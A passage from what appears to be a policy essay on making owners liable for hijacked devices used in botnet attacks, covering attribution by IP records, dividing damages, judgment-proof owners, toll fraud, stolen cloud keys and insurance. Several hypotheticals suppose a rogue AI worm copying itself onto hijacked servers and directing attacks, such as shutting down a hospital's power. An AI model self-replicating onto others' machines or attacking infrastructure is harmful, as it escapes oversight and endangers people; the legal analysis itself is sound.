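Another reply is to define reasonable care as a short list of steps and to protect anyone who takes them from liability. Some American states give businesses similar protection. For households, the list would have to be very short, since only 24 percent of the warned Dutch customers completed five steps. It might contain only three steps: replacing the factory password, leaving automatic updates on, and disconnecting a device when its maker or provider says it is no longer safe. An owner can do all of these without understanding malware, and can remember whether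 he did them.

A list for firms could be longer. Britain already has Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate covering five areas of technical control. According to DSIT, 24 percent of businesses report having controls in all five, though only 5 percent hold the certificate. Any list would protect people who follow it from liability even after attackers had changed their methods. An adaptive AI worm would look for whatever the list left out, so somebody would have to revise it often.

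The last reply is to exempt households and make only firms liable. The Dutch data support this. Çetin and colleagues also followed the provider's business customers, who received no warnings. Fewer than 60 percent of these customers' infections disappeared within 14 days, and the median infection lasted 198 hours, three times as long as in unwarned households. The researchers suspect that firms restart their equipment less often. An attacker may therefore be able to use a firm's hijacked device for longer, and a firm is easier to find and sue than a household.

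Exempting households would leave out the connections where most Mirai infections occurred. The line between households and firms is also blurred, because some of the Dutch "households" were small businesses on consumer contracts, and several said the quarantine had stopped them working. A sensible compromise would require firms with employees to follow the short list from the start, and would make households and sole traders liable only if they ignored a proper warning. This would protect most people who could not have prevented the harm, but it would remove most of the incentive for households to act in advance, which was the purpose of Buterin's rule.

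### Whether AI tools change what owners can do

AI might make it reasonable to expect more of small owners. They could use agents like the Toronto worm's to look for weaknesses in their own devices. In Anthropic's experiments, a small model got software running on unfamiliar hardware. Such a model could presumably also help a household identify which of its devices is the camera, find its settings and check whether its maker still supports it. The Japanese owners got stuck on these steps.

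Cheaper precautions would also change the result of Learned Hand's test. In the earlier camera example, half an hour's work cost more than the $2 of expected harm. If an AI assistant reduced the work to five minutes, the precaution would cost about $1.67, and a court could find an owner negligent for skipping it.

If Formosa is right about KadNap, better tools for finding flaws would not have protected those 14,000 routers, because the maker had already fixed the flaws but the owners had not installed the updates. An assistant also cannot repair a camera that accepts only its maker's software, although it could advise the owner to throw the camera away.

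AI also gives owners less time to install updates, because a worm like the Toronto one could exploit a newly announced flaw within days. Two thirds of British businesses have no policy of updating within 14 days, and even those that do could be too late. People who install updates by hand cannot reasonably be expected to keep up, so automatic installation matters more than it did when Herley wrote.

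An AI assistant that manages a network needs control over it, which a hijacker could use. DSIT reports that 31 percent of British businesses are using, adopting or considering AI, and that only about a quarter of those have any practices for managing its security risks. A dental practice that installs an assistant to protect its network could easily end up with another system to secure.

No trial like the Dutch ones seems to have tested whether households with an AI assistant clean up their devices faster or avoid infection. Until one does, it would be premature for a court to treat not using such a tool as carelessness. It would be fairer to expect its use first from the internet providers and security contractors that already look after many customers' equipment, because they can test a tool once and use it for thousands of people. Households might then only have to leave the protection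 switched on.

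## Proving a hijacking and dividing the damages

Even an owner who plainly should have secured a device will pay nothing unless somebody can connect it to the harm. The third premise of Buterin's argument is that somebody can make this connection. To do so, a claimant has to prove that a particular device took part in the attack, that the defendant owned it at the time, that the defendant's carelessness let an intruder in, and that the device contributed to the loss.

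### Whether the device took part

The victim of a flood of traffic usually starts with a list of the internet addresses it appeared to come from. The list can be wrong, because a machine can put a false source address on what it sends. In a reflection attack, hijacked machines send small requests to open servers, giving the victim's address as the source, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. The victim's records then show the addresses of the servers, which were not hijacked, instead of those of the hijacked machines.

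Some botnets cannot forge the source addresses of their traffic. One is Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai that has launched floods of more than 20 terabits per second. According to *Aisuru and Related TurboMirai Botnet DDoS Attack Mitigation and Suppression* (Dobbins, 2025), an analysis for the security company Netscout, Aisuru's malware lacks the device privileges needed to forge addresses, and most home internet providers block forged addresses anyway. Dobbins concludes that providers can trace the traffic to individual subscribers. Radware, a rival company, calls attribution based on source addresses "fundamentally unreliable" in *Was it Aisuru?*, but it is mainly asking which botnet launched an attack, and someone suing the owner of a camera doesn't need to know that. For floods like Aisuru's, the evidence that a device took part is probably fairly good.

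A hijacking is harder to prove when the machine does something less noticeable, such as hiding the source of a criminal's login to a stolen bank account. Inspecting a router months later may not show whether it was hijacked at the time. According to *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023), most of the turnover of devices in the botnets Hajime and Mozi comes from restarts. A clean router may therefore have been part of the attack, and an infected one may have joined the botnet afterwards.

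The best evidence would be a permanent identifier for each machine. In Torpig, a botnet that stole financial data, each infected computer reported to the criminals' server every 20 minutes and sent an identifying number derived from its hard disk, according to slides from UC Santa Barbara (2013). An investigator with the server's records could in principle have matched an entry to a particular computer. Most botnets have no such identifier. Hajime's devices have an identifying key, but they create a new one each time they restart.

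### Who had the address

As with Mirai, a claimant with a genuine IP address still needs the internet provider's records to find the customer. The exact time of the attack matters because some providers change addresses every day. Böck, Levin and colleagues report in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* that Telefónica in Spain reassigned about 90 percent of its addresses at intervals of exactly 24 hours, while Bell Canada followed no discernible schedule. If the victim's clock was an hour wrong, the provider could name the household that had the address before or after the attack.

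Several devices can also share an address. A home router normally gives everything in the house the same public address, so the provider's records identify the household but not the camera, the television or a visitor's laptop. Many providers also share each public address among customers, a practice known as carrier-grade network address translation, because unused IPv4 addresses have run out. One address may then represent hundreds or thousands of customers, according to Giotsas and Fayed's *One IP address, many users*. To find the right customer, the provider needs a record of which connection each customer was using at that moment. Sharing addresses this way is especially common in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, so claimants there would be more likely to accuse the wrong person.

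These two problems distort the count of hijacked machines in opposite directions. The Torpig researchers saw 1.2 million addresses but only about 180,000 computers, because each computer had used several addresses. With Conficker, a worm that spread through Windows computers from 2008, shared addresses may have hidden some machines. Hiller (2015), in *Civil Cyberconflict*, gives an estimate of five to six million addresses and perhaps 13 million computers.

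Böck and colleagues found a way to correct for changing addresses. If a provider gives each customer a new address every d days and researchers watch for T days, a single machine appears under (d + T)/d addresses on average. With daily changes and a week of observation, that is eight addresses, because the machine usually has one address for part of the first day and another for part of the last. Eight thousand addresses would mean about a thousand machines. This estimate could help a court decide how many owners should share a loss, but not who they are.

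Even an accurate IP address can't be traced to a customer once the provider has deleted its records. German providers mostly keep them for only a few days, according to taz's *Neuer Anlauf für die Speicherung von IP-Adressen*. The German cabinet has approved a bill that would require providers to keep them for three months, mainly to help the police. A separate draft would let some civil claimants use the records, so that victims of online abuse could find out whom to sue. A Bundestag committee held a hearing on the retention bill in October 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Anhörung zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung im Strafverfahren* (2026). The bill was still before parliament in mid-November, when the Piratenpartei's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026) urged members of parliament to reject storing the data of people not suspected of a crime.

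Three months of address records might be enough for a victim who knows at once that an attack has happened, but not after a slow intrusion in which an AI used a machine in spring and the damage appeared in winter. A legislature that wanted owner liability to work would have to make providers keep records of everyone's addresses for longer, and the loss of privacy should count against the rule.

### How the intruder got in

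Proving that the owner was careless requires evidence of how and when the hijacking happened. The SocksEscort botnet, which sold access to hijacked routers, shows why this is difficult. According to the FBI's *AVrecon Malware-Infected Routers Exploited as Residential Proxies by SocksEscort* (2026), the botnet's operators used known security flaws to install malware called AVrecon, and they targeted about 1,200 device models. Makers had fixed some of the flaws, but the updates often did not install automatically, and unsupported models generally received none.

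On some devices, the operators replaced the router's built-in software with a version that contained AVrecon and silently disabled updates. A router with three-year-old software might belong to an owner who neglected it or to one who tried to update it but was blocked by the malware. Even a successful update after the infection might not have removed AVrecon. Lumen's *Routers from the underground* reports that owners rarely noticed anything wrong and that the malware had operated undetected for more than two years. Without knowing when a device became infected, nobody can say whether a patch was available at the time.

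The way a botnet usually spreads is weak evidence of whether a particular victim was careless. Even if KadNap spread through unpatched flaws, as Ars Technica reported, some of the routers it hijacked could have belonged to careful owners. Precautions can also fail. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* describes two botnets, KimWolf and JackSkid, that targeted devices normally shielded from the internet by a firewall.

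Under the German approach to stolen cars, a legislature could make large owners prove that they were careful, which would ease this problem. But this would also give data centres a reason to delete records that a claimant might use against them, so the law would have to specify which records they must keep and for how long.

### What the SocksEscort takedown revealed

On 11 March 2026, police in several countries took down 24 servers and seized 34 internet domains belonging to SocksEscort. According to Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026), the service had compromised 369,000 routers and other devices in 163 countries and had about 124,000 customers.

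That figure is uncertain. The FBI also describes 369,000 devices, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware* says that SocksEscort had offered access to about 369,000 different *addresses* since the summer of 2020. Only about 8,000 routers were on sale in February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices* spreads the 369,000 over 16 years, which doesn't fit the Justice Department's start date. If the department's description is accurate, the number of machines could be much lower. The department also counted addresses in an earlier case. Its *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation* gives a total of more than 19 million.

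The seized servers could be far more useful to a claimant than the totals. Every infected router contacted its control server once a minute to check for instructions. If the operators logged these contacts, the police may have a record of when each address belonged to the botnet. The police would still need internet providers' records to find the owners, and a private claimant would need the police to share their findings.

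The takedown also revealed the most common models among the infected devices. Of the 20 the FBI lists, Zyxel made nine and TP-Link made four. The list partly reflects how many of each model people own and which flaws the attackers knew, so it doesn't prove that these makers were the most careless. But it does show that investigators can identify the products in a botnet more easily than they can identify the buyers.

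Courts sometimes let the authorities go further and disable malware on the hijacked machines. In the FBI's 2011 operation against the Coreflood botnet, the government took over the control servers and sent the malware a command to stop. Krone, writing for JIPEL, a New York University law journal, quotes an assurance that the command would not let the government "examine or copy the contents of the victim computers". This protected the owners' privacy, but it also meant the operation collected no evidence about whether they had been careful. Krone also describes a 2014 seizure in which Microsoft pursued about 18,000 malicious web addresses and cut off more than five million, many of them belonging to innocent customers. A mistake on that scale would be much worse if each address on the list led to a demand for damages.

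Taking down a botnet's servers doesn't repair the hijacked devices, and Dobbins warns that other botnets often hijack them again. A second hijacking could be the clearest evidence of carelessness. If the police told an owner through his internet provider that his router had been in a botnet, and it joined another one six months later, he would find it hard to claim that he had no reason to act.

### When no single device was needed

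Suppose 100,000 hijacked cameras each send 6 megabits per second to an online payment service, a total of 600 gigabits per second. The service fails at 300 gigabits per second and loses $5 million. The claimant has somehow identified every camera's owner and proved that each was careless.

If one camera had stayed out of the attack, the service would still have received 599.994 gigabits and failed. The same is true of every camera, so under the ordinary "but for" test of causation no owner caused the loss. Even if half of the owners had secured their cameras, the rest could still have brought down the service.

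But if the attacker had used exactly 50,000 cameras, each would have been necessary, and each owner would have caused the whole loss. The result depends on how many spare cameras the attacker had, which has nothing to do with how careful any owner was.

Owners of routers used for fraud could make the same excuse as the architects, that the hacker had plenty of other machines to choose from. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a Pennsylvania manufacturer lost $700,000 to criminals who used SocksEscort, a service that sold access to hacked routers. Even if the criminals used only one router, its owner could argue that they could have used any of the thousands of others on sale.

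Courts have long been willing to treat each of several combined causes as a cause of the harm, as in the case of the two fires. A court could therefore hold the camera owners responsible, but it would still have to decide how much each owner owes.

### Four ways to divide the loss

Under joint and several liability, the payment service could collect the whole $5 million from any one owner, who could then try to recover the others' shares. The rule protects victims when some wrongdoers have disappeared. But with 100,000 defendants, the service could collect everything from a dental practice that owned one hijacked camera, leaving the practice to seek repayment from the other 99,999 owners. Many American states have restricted the rule, partly because of cases much less extreme than this one.

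Under several liability, each owner pays only their own share, so the service bears the shares of owners it cannot find. Courts have developed three versions of this idea for cases where the ordinary test fails.

The first is market-share liability. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman said that DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, had caused her cancer. She couldn't tell which of about 200 companies had made the pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market, and each had to pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills. Camera owners have no market share, and if the logs are good, the payment service knows whose cameras took part. The rule would fit better if the logs were missing and the service sued the cameras' makers, which know how many they sold.

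English courts faced a different gap in the evidence in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers exposed them to it, and scientists could not determine which exposure was responsible. The House of Lords held that an employer was liable if it had materially increased the risk. *Barker v Corus* (2006) then limited each employer to a share of the damages based on its contribution to that risk, but Parliament quickly restored full liability for mesothelioma.

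*Fairchild* fits a case in which an AI has copies on 500 hijacked servers and one of the servers sends the command that shuts down a hospital's power. If nobody can tell which server sent it, each owner might owe a five-hundredth of the loss under *Barker*, because each increased the risk. *Fairchild* doesn't fit the cameras very well, because all of them sent traffic. English judges have kept the *Fairchild* exception narrow, so a legislature would probably have to extend it to cover hijacked servers.

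*Paroline v. United States* (2014) is the closest of these cases to a botnet attack. Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse, two of which showed a victim known in court as Amy. She sought nearly $3.4 million from him for lost income and counselling, although thousands of other people had viewed images of her. An appeals court held Paroline liable for the full amount. He argued that her losses would have been the same without him.

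The Supreme Court rejected both positions by five votes to four. It told the trial court to choose an amount that reflected Paroline's relative part in causing the loss and was neither severe nor merely symbolic. Relevant factors included the number of other offenders and whether he had distributed the images. Chief Justice Roberts objected in dissent that the law gave judges no workable way to calculate such an amount. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting separately, would have made Paroline liable for the whole loss.

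Under the ruling, a court can hold one person among thousands liable for part of a loss that would have been the same without him. But Paroline had knowingly committed a crime, and the law he broke required him to compensate his victim. The reasons for making him pay more than a token sum are much weaker for someone who neglected to secure a camera. Congress later set a minimum payment of $3,000 for offenders like Paroline and created a fund from which victims can take a fixed payment.

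### Fifty dollars each

Dividing the payment service's loss equally comes to $50 per camera. The Shapley value, a method economists use to divide a joint result, gives the same answer. In this method, the cameras join the attack one at a time in random order, and the whole loss is assigned to the camera that makes the service fail, which is always the 50,000th to join. Each camera has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being in that position, so its average share of the $5 million loss is $50.

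Now add a hijacked server that sends 100 times as much as a camera, or 600 megabits per second.

| Rule | Each camera owner owes | The server's owner owes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary "but for" test | Nothing | Nothing |
| Equal share for each owner | $50 | $50 |
| Share of the traffic | $49.95 | $4,995 |
| Shapley value | $49.95 | About $5,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $5 million | Up to $5 million |

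No lawyer would sue for $50, since filing the claim could cost more. The server's $5,000 might justify a small claim, but not a trial with experts on network traffic. Real losses can also be much smaller. The U.S. Department of Justice said some victims of Aisuru and three other botnets reported losing tens of thousands of dollars. A loss of $50,000 would come to 50 cents per camera.

The Justice Department says these four botnets launched hundreds of thousands of attacks. If one camera took part in a thousand of them and its share of the damage was 50 cents each time, the total would be $500, easily enough to justify replacing the camera. But no single victim would have a reason to sue the owner for 50 cents.

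If a catastrophe caused $5 billion in losses, each camera owner would owe about $50,000 and the server's owner about $5 million. Claims against either would be worth bringing, but most households could not pay.

Dividing damages by traffic would also assign nothing to a server that directs an attack without sending traffic to the victim. Suppose an AI running on one hijacked GPU server directs the 100,000 cameras, and the attack cannot happen without that server. Its Shapley share is about half the loss, or $2.5 million, because in half of the random orders at least 50,000 cameras have joined before it. Each camera's share falls to $25. A judge might well find this division sensible, since it puts the most pressure on the owner whose machine mattered most.

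If the AI has a spare copy, so that either of two servers could direct the attack, each server owner's Shapley share falls to about $625,000. With ten such servers, it falls to about $488. An owner who carelessly gave the AI somewhere to run would owe almost nothing because nine other owners had done the same. A legislature that wanted to deter this should replace the Shapley formula, for example by dividing half of the loss equally among all the servers that ran copies, which would make each of the ten owners liable for $250,000.

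### Suing only the large owners

The simplest way around the $50 problem is to ignore households and sue the operators of large machines. This would work reasonably well for GPU servers, which are few, have identifiable owners and often have good records.

It works less well if the court measures size by traffic. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* compares a flood of 12 terabits per second with the bandwidth of 56,075 typical American home connections, which works out at about 214 megabits per second each. A household with a fast connection could therefore contribute more than a third as much as the server in the example. A threshold based on the kind of owner, such as a company with employees or a data centre, would be easier to apply.

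Under several liability, the large owners would also pay only their own shares. In the example with one server, the payment service would recover about $5,000 of its $5 million. Making the server's owner pay the whole loss would compensate the service, but he would pay a thousand times the amount proportional to his traffic because nobody else was worth suing.

### Claims against many owners at once

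Class actions usually combine many small claims against one defendant, whereas the victim of a hijacking has small claims against many defendants. American federal courts allow a claimant to sue a group of defendants through a representative, but this is rare, partly because each defendant could have a different defence. One owner might have installed every update, while another had already sold the hijacked camera.

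The payment service could instead send demand letters, as German rights holders did. Suppose it costs $11 to identify and write to each owner, and 30 percent of owners pay their $50 share to avoid trouble. If the service reached all 100,000 owners, it would spend $1.1 million and collect $1.5 million, leaving $400,000 towards a loss of $5 million. It would also frighten 100,000 households, some of them wrongly identified.

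Most of the owners would probably live abroad. Of the 8,000 routers that SocksEscort was selling in February, 2,500 were in the United States. If the cameras followed the same pattern, an American claimant could reach 31,250 owners and would be left with only $125,000 after costs. Under joint and several liability, those owners might have to cover the foreign owners' shares too, which would raise the average bill from $50 to $160.

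Suing owners abroad would mean asking foreign providers for customers' names, which local privacy law might forbid, and then persuading foreign courts to enforce American judgments. The police needed help from eight countries to take down SocksEscort's 24 servers. They could justify that effort because the servers ran the whole botnet, but a plaintiff couldn't justify it to collect $50 in damages from the owner of one router.

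### Fixed penalties and a fund

A regulator could avoid most of these calculations. It could investigate a botnet once, obtain the records from the police and providers, and fine owners a fixed amount for leaving a device connected after a warning. It would not have to show how much harm each device did, or even that the device took part in a particular attack. The fine could also apply to the owner of the camera that did 50 cents of harm to each of a thousand victims.

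Such a fine would be closer to the gun-storage laws than to Buterin's proposal, because owners would pay for having an insecure device, not for a catastrophe. The victims would get nothing unless the law passed the money on to them. The regulator would still need to identify the right household, using the same address records as a claimant.

A fund could pay victims without identifying anyone responsible. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau similarly uses money from insurers to compensate people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A charge of 50 cents on each of 20 million new devices would raise $10 million a year, enough to compensate the victims of two attacks like the one on the payment service. The fund could pay regardless of how many of the cameras were abroad. It would be far too small for a catastrophe, so the government would have to borrow or contribute money after one.

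A flat charge gives nobody a reason to secure anything, because careful and careless people pay the same. A legislature could instead base the charge on the share of each maker's products that turned up in botnets, so a maker that shipped safer routers would pay less. Takedowns already produce some of the evidence needed, such as the FBI's list of infected models. But the charge would fall on makers, and owners would feel it only as a small difference in price.

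## Whether having to pay would make owners take more care

A levy on new devices could compensate victims, but Buterin's proposal also depends on its fourth premise, that the prospect of paying would change what owners do. Economists measure the force of a legal threat by multiplying the probability of having to pay by the amount. An owner who thinks this way takes a precaution only if it costs less than it can be expected to save him in payments. Under Buterin's rule the amount owed could be enormous, but the probability of having to pay is small, and an owner can't pay more than he has.

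### A bill larger than the owner's savings

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed judgment-proof people, who have too few assets to pay the damages a court would award. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like a liability of $30,000. The socially optimal level of care x minimises x + p(x)L, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and L is the loss. A risk-neutral owner whose assets y are less than L minimises x + p(x)y instead, and takes no care at all if y is low enough.

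Suppose a catastrophe does $5 billion of damage through 1,000 servers, each with a different owner, and each owner owes $5 million. Each neglected server has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being used this way, and $200 a year of maintenance would remove the risk. The expected harm from each neglected server is $500 a year, so the maintenance is worth paying for. The table shows what the owners themselves could lose.

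| Owner | Most it can pay | Expected payment per year | If half of owners escape detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | $20,000 | $2 | $1 |
| Dental practice | $300,000 | $30 | $15 |
| Hosting company | $10 million | $500 | $250 |

Only the hosting company would pay for the maintenance. Raising the damages would not help, because the household and the practice already stand to lose everything. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish defendants who cannot pay from defendants who are never caught, two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. Better address records would help catch more owners, but even perfect records would only raise the household's expected payment from $1 to $2.

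A small penalty that owners expect to face does more to make them take care than a large one they think unlikely. If a regulator fined 5 percent of neglectful households $300 each year, the expected cost to each would be $15 a year, which is more than the value of the half hour it takes to secure a camera. This may be why German warning letters demanding a few hundred euros affected café owners so strongly.

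Large companies can be judgment-proof too. Shavell's example is an electric utility with only a hundred million dollars that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. A data-centre company could create the same problem deliberately by putting its servers in a subsidiary with few assets. A court would then have to hold the parent company liable for the subsidiary's debts, which American judges do only in exceptional cases.

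Shavell also found that negligence gives owners with few assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. Suppose a firm with $40,000 has a 10 percent chance of causing a $100,000 loss, and staff time worth $3,000 would cut the chance to 4 percent. Under strict liability, that work saves the firm 6 percent of $40,000, or $2,400, so the firm doesn't do it. Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing, so the work saves it 10 percent of $40,000, or $4,000. In *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, the ranking reverses when care takes money instead of effort, because money spent on precautions is no longer there for victims to claim. Shavell's result is therefore a safer guide for households, which mostly spend time on security, than for small firms, which usually pay a contractor.

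Another weakness of Buterin's rule is that owners would pay nothing until after a catastrophe, so they would have no chance to learn from paying for smaller mistakes. In three other settings, owners have had to pay smaller amounts earlier.

### Hacked telephone switches

In the late 1980s many companies bought telephone switches, called private branch exchanges, that let travelling employees dial in and make long-distance calls at the company's expense. Hackers found the access codes and used them to make their own calls. *Telecom Fraud* (1994), a notice of proposed rules from the FCC, America's telecoms regulator, gives estimates of $1 billion to $5 billion in annual losses from telephone fraud of all kinds.

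Jiffy Lube, a chain of car-maintenance shops, installed such a switch at its Baltimore headquarters in 1988 and chose "LUBE" as the code. Within months it was billed $55,727.39 for calls it said it had not made, and it refused to pay. In *American Telephone & Telegraph Co. v. Jiffy Lube International, Inc.*, Judge Kaufman (1993) held that it had to. AT&T's published terms made customers responsible for calls that originated at their numbers, and he thought it did not matter whether an intruder used a stolen office key or a computer. AT&T had argued that customers would have no incentive to secure their switches if they did not have to pay for such calls. Jiffy Lube owed money on its own phone bill rather than damages to a stranger, but it owed the money because someone else had taken over its equipment.

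Jiffy Lube reacted by switching the remote access off. Other customers bought protection. According to *Disconnecting Phone Fraud* (Addis, 1992), the carrier Sprint offered to limit a business's liability to the first $25,000 and cover further losses itself, up to $1 million. In return, the business had to use access codes of at least eight digits, delete the factory passwords and protect the ports used for remote maintenance. AT&T and MCI had similar plans. AT&T, which also made switches, promised a wide choice of security options but insisted that the customer controlled the equipment and should bear the responsibility.

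This is encouraging for owner liability because the bills created a market for protection. A carrier that could watch the traffic sold it to owners who took a few specific steps, and a four-letter code would not have qualified. But the carriers also had their own reasons to act. They lost money when customers disputed the bills, and Sprint was competing for business.

Customers complained that carriers had too little reason to help prevent fraud. A securities-industry group told the FCC that carriers had cracked down on calling-card fraud, where the law limited a cardholder's liability to $50, and that hackers had then moved to company switches, where the customer paid. The group proposed that a carrier should bear the loss if it failed to report suspicious traffic within 30 minutes, and that a customer should bear it after declining monitoring or ignoring a warning. The FCC asked Calabresi's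 question, whether to divide losses according to who had been best placed to prevent them.

The FCC never adopted a rule on who pays when intruders make calls through a customer's phone system. In *Gerri Murphy Realty, Inc. v. AT&T Corporation* (2001), a Georgia real estate agency owed $90,270.89 in charges, including calls that intruders had made through its phone system in September 1999. The FCC held that AT&T had no duty to warn customers about such fraud or to tell them about its protection plans. By then AT&T automatically limited a customer's liability to $25,000 for the period before AT&T gave notice of the fraud, and halved the charges if the customer noticed first. Customers could pay to lower the limit to $2,000 or zero. The FCC thought these terms gave customers a proper incentive to secure their systems.

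It is much less clear how far the incentive worked. Nobody seems to have compared owners who faced the bills with similar owners who did not. In December 1995, *System Security and Toll Fraud* (1995), part of an AT&T equipment manual, still reported that fraud through voice messaging had risen dramatically. Opponents of a rule to protect payphone owners told the FCC that in some areas only a minority of those owners had bought the available blocking services. They had an interest in blaming the owners, but if they were right, even a recurring bill had not persuaded most owners in those areas to buy the services.

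Carriers still charge hacked businesses. Fidelity Communications' *Toll Fraud Education* tells businesses they are responsible whether or not a carrier tries to stop the calls. American Family Insurance's *Phone fraud and robocall awareness* reports that carriers usually cover such charges for households. Carriers seem to distinguish between firms and households by habit, and a hijacking law would need to write that distinction down. One hacked firm avoided its bill in court because the provider's security was inadequate, according to SecureLogix's *Firm Avoids a Toll Fraud Charge* (2014).

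### Stolen cloud accounts and AI keys

Someone who steals a cloud password or an API key, the code that lets a program use an AI service, can run up charges in the owner's name. According to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, Amazon's cloud agreement makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, including unauthorised activity, unless Amazon breached the agreement.

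A hijacked account can leave its owner with a ruinous bill. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a small Mexican company that normally spent about $180 a month on Google's AI services. In two days in February, a thief using its key spent $82,314.44. Google had not reduced the bill by early March. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that Jesse Davies, an Australian consultant, received a bill of about $18,400 after setting a budget of about $7.

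Davies took care to use two-factor authentication, separate billing accounts and a different key for each project, but he had forgotten a key in a project he had published. Owners who know they will have to pay can still overlook a weakness they don't remember creating. Davies's budget did not stop the spending, and Google's system automatically raised his limit as the thief spent more. Tech Newsday's *Google Cloud users report API key abuse leading to massive AI bills* reports that the limits for higher customer tiers are $20,000 to $100,000 and that some users waited up to 36 hours for detailed usage data.

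Google could have prevented much of this with a firm spending limit, which would have cost far less than the losses. It announced one in March 2026, long after competitors such as OpenAI had dealt with the problem (PPC Land, *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*, 2026). According to a reply to zanbezi's post *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, Google now cut off customers in the lowest paid tier at $250 a month by default. In June, Google's Gemini service stopped accepting unrestricted keys. These changes probably did more to protect careless customers than the fear of a bill had.

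Providers often forgive part of the debt, but unpredictably. In *account hacked still charged with bill*, a post on Amazon's support forum, a former student describes a $7,400 bill on an account he had not used for three years. Amazon waived just under $6,000 as a one-off. *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Google repaid two customers after The Register published their complaints, but kept its policy of raising limits automatically. Sprint's customers had a reason to take precautions because they knew in advance which ones would limit their losses, but a refund that depends on persistence or newspaper coverage gives owners no such reason.

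The cloud bills also give reason to doubt that liability reaches the best defendant by itself. Like the British banks that Anderson described, Google did not bear the cost of the fraud and was slow to prevent it. An owner-liability law could have the same effect if it let cloud companies pass the whole loss to their tenants by contract.

### Fines for hacked operators in China

China can fine owners even if nobody sues them. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, applies to "network operators", a term broad enough to cover almost any organisation with a website or an internal network. They must protect their networks against malware and intrusion, and keep network logs for at least six months. In 2017 police in Yibin, a city in Sichuan, fined a teacher-training centre 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, after hackers got in through a serious flaw in its website. They also fined the head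 of the centre 5,000 yuan.

Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 raised the penalties. Before that, an ordinary operator could be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but only if it refused to correct the problem or the failure had harmed network security. Authorities can now fine an operator up to 50,000 yuan for a first failure that did no harm, and 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if it refuses to correct the problem or the failure causes harm. For the worst outcomes, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions, the fine can reach 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), plus up to 1 million yuan for each responsible manager.

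These fines have the advantages of a fixed penalty over Buterin's rule. Fines on individual managers also partly solve the judgment-proof problem, because a manager still has to pay when the company has no assets. Even the largest fine would be tiny compared with the damage from a catastrophe, but that matters little if smaller fines are frequent enough.

It is hard to tell whether China's fines make owners take more care. Chinese police publish selected cases as warnings, which don't show what share of hacked operators paid anything. The system also needs inspectors with wide powers, under a law that requires internet companies to check their users' real names. Buterin favoured liability because it could work without such a central authority, so the Chinese example supports fines more than it supports his reason for proposing liability.

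### Turning a remote risk into a yearly price

Insurers could bill owners regularly for this risk without a regulator. In the example of the 1,000 servers, an insurer that covered the full $5 million would charge about $500 a year before expenses. If the $200 of maintenance reduced the risk by four fifths, the premium would fall to $100. The dental practice, which had no reason to act when it stood to lose only $30 a year, would cut its premium by $400 by spending $200. Many cyber policies already cover claims that the policyholder's system spread malware or took part in a denial-of-service attack.

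The practice would not buy such a policy voluntarily, though. Shavell pointed out that an owner with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70 percent of his premium on losses he would never have borne. For the practice, which has $300,000 at stake out of $5 million, the figure is 94 percent. A legislature would have to make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers.

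Compulsory insurance improves care only if insurers can see how careful the owner is. If they cannot, Shavell found, a fully insured owner takes no care, which is worse than having no insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that requiring owners to have either insurance or a minimum level of assets can push people of modest means out of an activity. An insurer can spot an unpatched server by scanning a firm's network from outside, but it is much harder to learn whether anyone responds to an alarm at night. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel an electronics company's policy, saying the company had wrongly claimed to protect its systems with multi-factor authentication. The company agreed to the cancellation, but checking such claims only after a loss does little to prevent the loss.

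Sprint's plan avoided this problem because the insurer was also the carrier and could monitor the calls. A cloud company could similarly insure its tenants, since it can see when a rented machine starts behaving strangely.

Exclusions are a more serious gap. After the NotPetya malware attack in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023. By then Lloyd's of London had told its insurers that their cyber policies must exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. An attack by a rogue AI with no government behind it might fall outside that exclusion, but the insurer would have good reason to dispute who was responsible. Insurers write such exclusions for the largest disasters, which are the ones Buterin's rule is about.

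Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. If their guess were wrong by a factor of ten, the $500 premium would be either $50 or $5,000, and only the higher figure would get much attention from a busy owner.

Finally, the losses would arrive together. An insurer with 10,000 policies like the practice's would collect $5 million a year and expect one claim a year. If hijackings were independent, it would face more than four claims in a year only about once every 270 years. But an AI worm that exploits one flaw could hit every policyholder in the same week, causing $50 billion in claims. The insurer would be judgment-proof itself, and because it cannot lose more than its capital, it would have less reason to set premiums that reflect the full risk of such an event. A government could promise to cover losses above a certain level, as several do for terrorism, but it would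 then need to require security standards itself.

### Rewards for a security programme

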